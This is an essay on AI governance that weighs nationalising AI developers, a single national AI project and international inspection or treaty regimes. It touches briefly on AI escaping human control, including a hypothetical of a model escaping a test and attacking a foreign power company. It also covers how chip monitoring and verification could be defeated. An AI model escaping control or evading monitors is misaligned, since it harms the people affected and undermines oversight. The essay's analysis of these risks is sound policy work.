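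A 5% holding would give the government little say over which models a company releases, but Senator Sanders's bill would give it much more. AI companies with over $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax of half their stock, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A seven-member commission would use the shares to vote down harmful decisions. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill had little chance under a Republican Congress. Democrats won the November midterms, but Trump could still veto it.

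"Soft nationalisation" has two meanings. Adam Thierer uses it for equity stakes and profit-sharing deals (R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Others use it for a state gradually gaining control through contracts, reviews and threats. The United States has already partly done the latter, with its "voluntary" model reviews, its accord with developers and its demand for "any lawful use" of military AI. Such pressure can work without a formal order. In March, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged deference to the government while calling its treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent" (Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026)).

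### Why people want public ownership

A single government project would have no domestic rival to beat, so it would not need the exception in the big developers' safety frameworks that lets them loosen safeguards if a competitor is less careful. Having one project would also mean fewer chances of an accident. If five developers each ran an independent 5% risk of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one did so would be about 23%. A single project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below 23%, but the risk might be higher if the project was hurrying to beat another state.

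Security is the second argument. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that the leading labs would merge under government leadership, partly because start-ups can't keep out foreign spies. A RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Intelligence agencies can warn of planned thefts and check staff against secret files, which companies can't do.

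Companies also have too little reason to pay for the security they could provide. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $2 billion and the rest of the country $50 billion, and that $1 billion of extra security would cut the chance of theft from 20% to 10%. The developer would save only $200 million in expected losses, so it wouldn't buy the security, even though the country as a whole would save $5.2 billion.

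A government could solve this problem by paying for the security or requiring it, without owning the developer. Ownership doesn't guarantee secrecy either. Soviet spies stole the design of the atomic bomb from the US government's Manhattan Project. In 2017 a cyberattack using a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency disrupted hospitals across England.

The third argument is about who deserves the gains from AI. Economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argue that public money funded much of the research behind AI and that everyone's data helped train the models (Khanna, 2026, in *Who should own AI?*). The senator's office estimates that his fund would hold $7 trillion of stock and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year.

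That would be a large benefit, but owning shares could make the government a worse regulator. If a safety delay reduced a company's value by $1 billion, a state with half the shares would lose $500 million. Voters would also notice a smaller dividend sooner than a slightly lower risk of disaster. Alaska pays its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Its governor cut the dividend in 2016 and abandoned his re-election campaign two years later, and the winner had promised to restore the full amount. A tax on AI profits creates a similar temptation, but it doesn't put the same officials in charge of both the dividend and safety.

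Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors give up on them. That looks unlikely for now at Anthropic, whose shares rose after it announced a delay in November. Under their plan, Congress would oversee the research, as it does at national laboratories, and local or regional utilities would run the datacentres. The new agencies would try to make AI useful instead of trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take over for the opposite reason, to reach AGI before China. A public lab's choice between these aims would affect its safety at least as much as who owned it.

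Altman's support for public ownership has been narrower. In November 2025 he suggested that governments build and own AI infrastructure and keep the returns, according to AFP's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025). At the time, OpenAI was facing questions about how it would pay for its own computing. A government would not learn what AI models could do just by owning the datacentres they run in.

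In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He notes that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% but goes on developing it. Outsiders can't tell whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to impress investors, which is a good reason to put independent inspectors inside the companies. It is a weaker reason to nationalise them, because a government could classify what its own lab was doing, as the US government did at Hanford.

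### One project or several?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson give the most careful argument against a single project in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They argue that merging Western developers would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much, because teams within the project could still compete and regulation could slow separate companies too. A merger would also end any useful competition over safety, because rival developers have a reason to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

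If the United States pooled its chips, it might get far enough ahead of China to slow down when the work became most dangerous. But China might pool its chips as well, steal more or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy could also cancel out the American gains. And a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it hard to tell voters that it was stopping.

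In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a bigger lead can leave everyone worse off if enmity grows proportionally more. With illustrative values of 0.4 for the lead and 0.5 for enmity, the risk of disaster is 20%. Raising the lead to 0.6 would remove the risk if enmity stayed the same. But if China saw the merger as a bid for dominance and enmity rose to 1, the risk would be 40%.

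The third step in their argument is about power. A single project would have closer ties to the president than any one company, and its lack of competitors would make an AI-enabled coup easier. If the project kept its best models to itself, everyone else would be relatively weaker. Congress could limit what the project may do or require it to share its models with private firms. But the project would share them only as long as that rule lasted, because it would not need customers as a company does.

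Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be harder to steal from but a more attractive target. It might therefore keep model weights away from criminals and smaller states without doing much to stop China from stealing them.

They conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but they are very unsure. Much depends on how likely AI is to escape human control, which they put below 10%. Suppose, for example, that a single project would cut that risk by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control starts at 10%, the project lowers it by two points, less than the three it adds to the risk of dictatorship. If it starts at 30%, the project lowers it by six points, so someone more worried about misalignment could accept all their other reasoning and still want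 a single project.

Two years later, their hope that regulation would restrain racing companies looks too optimistic for the United States, where Congress has not limited how fast companies may develop AI. Their fear of concentrated power looks better founded. When the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits, Anthropic, as a private company, could refuse and take its complaint to court. If Claude had belonged to a government project, the Pentagon would have needed only an order from the president.

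### Slower work, fewer experts, more favours

Thierer objects that officials would have to choose which firms and technical ideas to support, and argues that competition does this better. Khanna expects nationalised labs to progress more slowly and produce less capable AI, though he accepts that it might be safer. Many safety advocates would welcome slower progress, so this objection matters mainly to people who want AI's benefits soon or fear that China would take the lead.

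Losing good engineers is a more serious problem, because some of them work on safety. Most federal civil servants can't earn much more than $200,000 a year, while top AI researchers make millions. Schneier and Sanders would match pay to civil service levels and let those who object go elsewhere. A government could avoid losing them by having contractors run its labs, as the US does at its nuclear weapons laboratories, but then much the same people would do the work as now.

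Khanna also doubts the common comparison of AI with nuclear technology. Inspectors can guard uranium, but anyone can copy software, and people around the world have already downloaded capable Chinese models. He thinks the case for public ownership is strongest for frontier models and very weak for the thousands of firms that build products on them.

Government stakes in AI companies could also be misused politically. Techdirt describes Trump's interest in equity as a demand for a cut in exchange for not attacking the companies. OpenAI reportedly made its offer to reduce political pressure, which fits that description. A president could favour a company that gave up shares, punish one that didn't, and call both decisions public policy. Outright ownership would let the president decide directly what the models may output about the government.

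### Seven safety features for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a single American AI project less dangerous, but doesn't say whether there should be one. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, and looked to government agencies and risky industries for practices to copy. Her proposals are therefore based on informed judgement, and nobody has tried them together.

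| Feature | How it would work | A model for it |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report on models regularly, after each large increase in computing power, and when a dangerous ability appears | The intelligence agencies' emergency channel to the president |
| Pause protocols | Any technician can halt a training run, but longer halts need senior approval | Toyota factories, where any worker can stop the line |
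| Board oversight | Civilian experts must approve bigger training runs and internal uses of a model | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Special inspectors general |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rivals and plan for crises such as stolen weights or an internal coup | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
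| Verification project | Researchers develop ways to check that states are obeying a treaty on AI | A joint American and Soviet experiment in 1988 |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI researchers may do and how much they may speed up the work | None as close |

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, a technician who halts a run must justify it within about an hour, and the board decides whether the run resumes. To pass each checkpoint, the builders must give the board a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to stop at some point, perhaps for a long time.

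The board's power to refuse is therefore the hardest feature to keep. A president who had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to beat China would be under great pressure to overrule the board or replace its members. Congress gave less power than that to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the government's nuclear weapons sites. The Department of Energy must answer its recommendations but can reject them. The Manhattan Project had a panel of four physicists who could only advise. The project began as a race against Germany, but it continued after Germany's surrender and tested a bomb two months later.

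The auditors would be vulnerable too. In 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A judge later found that he had broken the law by firing eight of the inspectors general, but did not reinstate them. An administration can also weaken oversight without firing anyone, as the Pentagon did when it left most of its responsible-AI jobs empty.

The analysts who track China would face subtler pressure, since reports of a close race would help the project get money. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to separate them from the builders for this reason, but both groups would still answer to the same president. The emergency channel would probably last longest, because presidents want to hear about danger early. In its first year, the channel she would use as a model cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours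 to less than one.

### Which governments could be trusted with it?

Whether public ownership would be safer than regulated private development depends on the government. The most important question is whether courts and the legislature can stop its leader, and whether the leader obeys them. It also matters whether auditors can keep their jobs after reporting bad news, and whether civilians or the armed forces would run the project. A hostile rival close behind in AI development would make any government more likely to ignore its own rules. Capable developers outside the project would make abuses easier to detect.

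Switzerland does well on most of these questions. In 2025 its public universities released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download, and published its training data and methods. Apertus is far less capable than a frontier model, and the Swiss government isn't racing anyone. A public lab like this adds a competitor instead of removing one, so it poses little of the danger that worries Hadshar and Davidson. China is at the other extreme. The Communist Party can already direct private developers, so formal ownership might change less there, but no independent court could restrain a state project.

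The United States has independent courts, but its president can fire many of the people who would have to say no, and its government sees itself as racing China. Government ownership there looks more dangerous than well-regulated private development. The US doesn't have well-regulated private development either, but nationalisation is unlikely to get around Congress's failure to provide it. Hadshar and Davidson point out that both arrangements need a competent government to work well. If Congress can't agree on a law to block a company's dangerous model, it is unlikely to give a board the power to block the president's.

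## Could international bodies restrain both companies and states?

People who trust neither AI companies nor governments often look for an authority above both. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes American policymakers who assume companies have AI under control, and people in the industry who expect regulation to fix the problem. The book calls for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. A global rule has a great advantage over a national one because nobody who obeys it falls behind a foreign rival.

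An international body has no territory, taxes or police of its own. It relies on member states to fund it, admit its inspectors and punish those who break its rules, and they can stop at any time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto any penalty. A similar arrangement for AI would let the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, block penalties against themselves. Such a body is most useful to governments that want to be careful but fear that others will cheat.

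### Inspectors, a shared laboratory or a limit on training

Advocates have proposed three main designs. An inspectorate would leave development to companies and states but check that they followed agreed safety rules. A joint project would build frontier models for several countries. A treaty could ban training runs above a certain size, or stop all frontier training.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines an inspectorate and a joint project in a plan for four institutions:

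1. National regulators would require developers to give notice of any training run above about 10^26 operations. Later they could demand a risk assessment and approve or refuse the run.
2. An International AI Agency would agree common standards and check that members kept to them. It would also share the benefits of AI, which gives countries without frontier developers a reason to join.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.
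4. The United States and its allies would train frontier models together with companies, at heavily guarded sites.

The chip agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts nuclear exports to countries that don't accept IAEA safeguards. Cutting off a country's chips would give the AI agency a penalty that nobody could veto in the Security Council. The penalty would also work quickly, because AI chips go out of date within a few years and a country couldn't rely on a stockpile for long. Belfield argues that the joint project would be safer, more legitimate and harder to misuse than one run by a single state or a big technology company.

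Belfield wants governments to build all this gradually, starting with rules they already have. But in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of those rules, the executive order that made developers report their largest training runs. Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely start without China, because of hostility between the United States and China, existing American chip controls and fears of espionage. An agency made up of American allies could stop a smaller country from becoming a haven for careless developers, but it would do much less to reduce the rivalry that tempts Washington and Beijing to take risks.

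A joint project would share some of the dangers of a single national one, because it would also concentrate the most powerful AI in one place. Foreign partners could make it harder for a president to misuse the project, but only if they could stop the work. If the United States owned the sites and employed the guards, it might be able to ignore a partner's vote in a crisis.

### Letting the world buy shares

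*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies but letting people, funds and governments everywhere buy shares in them. One country might own up to 20% of a company. The host government, probably the United States, could still block unsafe products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign owners to sell.

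Bostrom gives three reasons for the plan. First, property law is old and familiar, whereas a new international project would depend on untested rules. Second, if influential people in many countries owned shares, they would oppose a seizure, and a rival state with a stake might race less hard. Third, the plan could start immediately because it resembles how the industry already works. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought the industry a little closer to it.

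Bostrom also argues that global shareholding is fairer than American nationalisation, which would exclude about 96% of humanity. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares, compared with 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and no one else. Both figures are very high, and rich shareholders would still have most of the votes.

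According to Bostrom, an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, would need huge sums from governments, would find theft hard to prevent with staff from all over the world, and wouldn't stop anyone from running a rival project. Intelsat, an international satellite consortium founded in the 1960s, gave members votes roughly in line with their investment, but the Soviet Union set up a competing network. Bostrom thinks that a UN project would be fairer in principle, but that powerful states would have little reason to give it control.

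These are good objections to joint projects, but Bostrom's plan deals mainly with who profits from AI and who can seize it. Foreign shareholders may want a fast launch as much as American ones, and most of the people a dangerous model could hurt would own few shares or none. Bostrom leaves safety rules to governments, and the US government has written few. The US government's promise not to interfere would also be hard to believe after the Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms.

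Bostrom suggests backing up the promise by letting datacentres run only while enough countries keep sending them a coded approval. If nine countries held keys and the datacentres needed six approvals, any four countries could shut them down by withholding theirs. The host government would be unlikely to agree to this because it would place a real check on its power.

### What inspectors could see

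Chips are much easier to monitor than software. Belfield notes that each controlled good used in nuclear work has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. Reports from just six companies could fill a basic register of chip owners.

Inspectors could then check a random sample. Suppose a datacentre's owner has registered 100,000 chips and secretly sent 2% of them elsewhere. If inspectors asked to see 200 chips chosen at random, they would have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98^200) of finding at least one missing. But the same audit would not detect 2,000 chips that the owner had smuggled in and never registered.

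Timing a chip's reply to a coded message can also help to prove where the chip is. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the sender, because the signal has to travel both ways. A slow reply proves less, because the network may have caused the delay.

The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Belfield expected the largest to need about five gigawatts by 2030, as much as a city of a million people. Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the chips are doing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that they would need monitors that could distinguish training a model from using one, and that current versions could not resist a determined state. If nobody trusted the monitors, governments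 could switch the chips off and let rivals confirm it, but they would also lose the use of existing AI.

| What a treaty might restrict | How to check | What could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Making new chips | Inspect the few factories that make them | New factories outside the treaty |
| Owning chips already sold | Registers, random audits and location tests | Smuggling, or military sites closed to inspectors |
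| Large training runs | Power use and monitors on the chips | Tampering, or splitting a run between small sites |
| Research on more efficient training | Interviews with researchers | Secret programmes, or AI that does the research |
| Keeping a dangerous model | No reliable method | A hidden copy |

The weights of the largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, so a country that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

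### How governments could lose the chance

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided they had to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. The treaty he has in mind would ban training that uses more than a certain amount of computing, move all large groups of chips into monitored datacentres and restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade. People could keep using existing models that weren't catastrophically dangerous.

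Better training methods could make such a treaty unenforceable. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. After two years, it would take about 11,000 at the slower rate, which inspectors could probably find, or about 28 at the faster rate, which could fit in an ordinary office. The treaty would therefore have to slow research as well as count chips. That means watching researchers, which people who distrust governments have good reason to dislike.

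The treaty would also have to take effect before anyone trained a dangerous model. Training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once criminals or a hostile state had the weights, governments would have to find every small cluster that could run them.

Politics could also close off the option. Chips might spread to countries that refuse inspections, businesses might grow dependent on constant improvements in AI, and AI companies might become rich enough to defeat any limit. A war between the United States and China would probably end any chance of an agreement. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should prepare early.

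Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous model broadly, to include one that could substantially help build a directly harmful model. By that standard governments may already be late, because OpenAI said in August that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, and later released the model. But his immediate recommendations are modest. He wants governments to track chips, encourage small buyers to rent computing instead of owning it, pay for better monitors, and require developers to report what their models can do. These steps would help even a government that never wanted to stop AI, because they would also expose smuggling and give officials earlier warning of dangerous models.

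Barnett also wants to keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, while pursuing diplomacy with China. The two aims conflict if China sees the controls as an attempt to hold it back. It may then build its own chip industry, which would give inspectors more factories to watch and leave Washington with less to offer in return for access.

### A treaty without inspectors

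The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the danger of relying on promises. It bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation.

When anthrax leaked at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Biological Weapons Convention gave other countries few ways to find out why. They could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was able to visit the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

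Before American and British experts toured four Soviet sites in January 1991, a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, had told Britain how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. Their hosts hid equipment and lied to them, but the visitors still left convinced that the Soviet Union was making weapons. The inspection was therefore useful despite the obstruction, though the visitors knew what to look for largely because of Pasechnik. An AI treaty would need similar help from insiders, since a datacentre running a secret training project might look like any other.

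The convention still has no inspectors. Belfield recounts that American drug companies lobbied against adding them in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets, and the United States rejected the draft rules in 2001. AI companies would probably make the same complaint with some justification, since an inspector could leak a method worth billions of dollars.

### What nuclear inspectors achieved

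The IAEA has been better at checking what states do. In 1992 it took samples showing that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than the country admitted. It also confirmed that South Africa had dismantled its six nuclear bombs. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today, partly because American promises to defend allies gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build their own.

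The IAEA's inspections have also failed. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site but missed a secret weapons programme partly on the same site, because they checked only the material Iraq had declared. The IAEA later gained wider access, but only in countries that agreed to it. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran restricted inspections, and the IAEA could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

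Speed is another problem. The IAEA, founded in 1957, took more than a decade to produce its model agreement for full inspections. An AI agency that took that long would be ready in the late 2030s.

The nuclear comparison also has a flaw that matters more than these failures, because an AI inspectorate would need to inspect the leaders in AI, while the IAEA mostly checks countries that have promised not to build a bomb. The NPT recognises five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, and does not require them to open their weapons sites to inspectors.

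Arms control between the superpowers is a better model for restraining states. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one. Barnett points to the later START treaties as evidence that deeply hostile states can accept intrusive checks. But both sides wanted those limits, and missiles, unlike AI models, are large objects that can't be copied onto a drive. The last of the START treaties expired in February 2026.

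### What exists in 2026

No international body can inspect a frontier developer or stop a training run. The UN General Assembly agreed in 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting of governments, both limited to non-military AI. The panel can't give orders, but it can help governments agree on the facts, as they would need to do for any stronger treaty.

Several governments have also linked their AI safety institutes in a network, which first met in November 2024. Its members, which do not include China, compare methods and test models together. The institutes depend largely on developers to hand over their models, so the network can't do much when a company declines, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

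The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has written a binding AI treaty. Countries began signing it in September 2024, and non-European ones can join. It requires governments to protect human rights and democracy when they use AI, including in welfare offices and ordinary policing. Each country has more freedom in how it applies the treaty to private companies. Countries that join report to one another on what they have done, and the treaty provides no fines.

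The treaty excludes national defence, and its members don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. Governments insist on such exemptions because they don't want foreigners examining their weapons or intelligence methods. But the exemptions free them from the treaty in the areas where secrecy already makes carelessness hardest to detect. Governments can also interpret "national security" broadly, as the Pentagon did when it used the term to blacklist a company over a contract dispute.

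Talks between the United States and China have advanced a little. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries had agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after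 an alert.

At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed regulation that would "control and stifle" AI, and said "we won't allow that to happen" (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)). China's president, Xi Jinping, called for the two countries to work together on AI safety. Xi sounded more willing to cooperate, but a general call for cooperation doesn't commit China to anything, and he has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese datacentres.

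Bessent announced after the summit that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same week, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent said it means that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who ordered an air campaign would satisfy that condition, even if software then chose every target.
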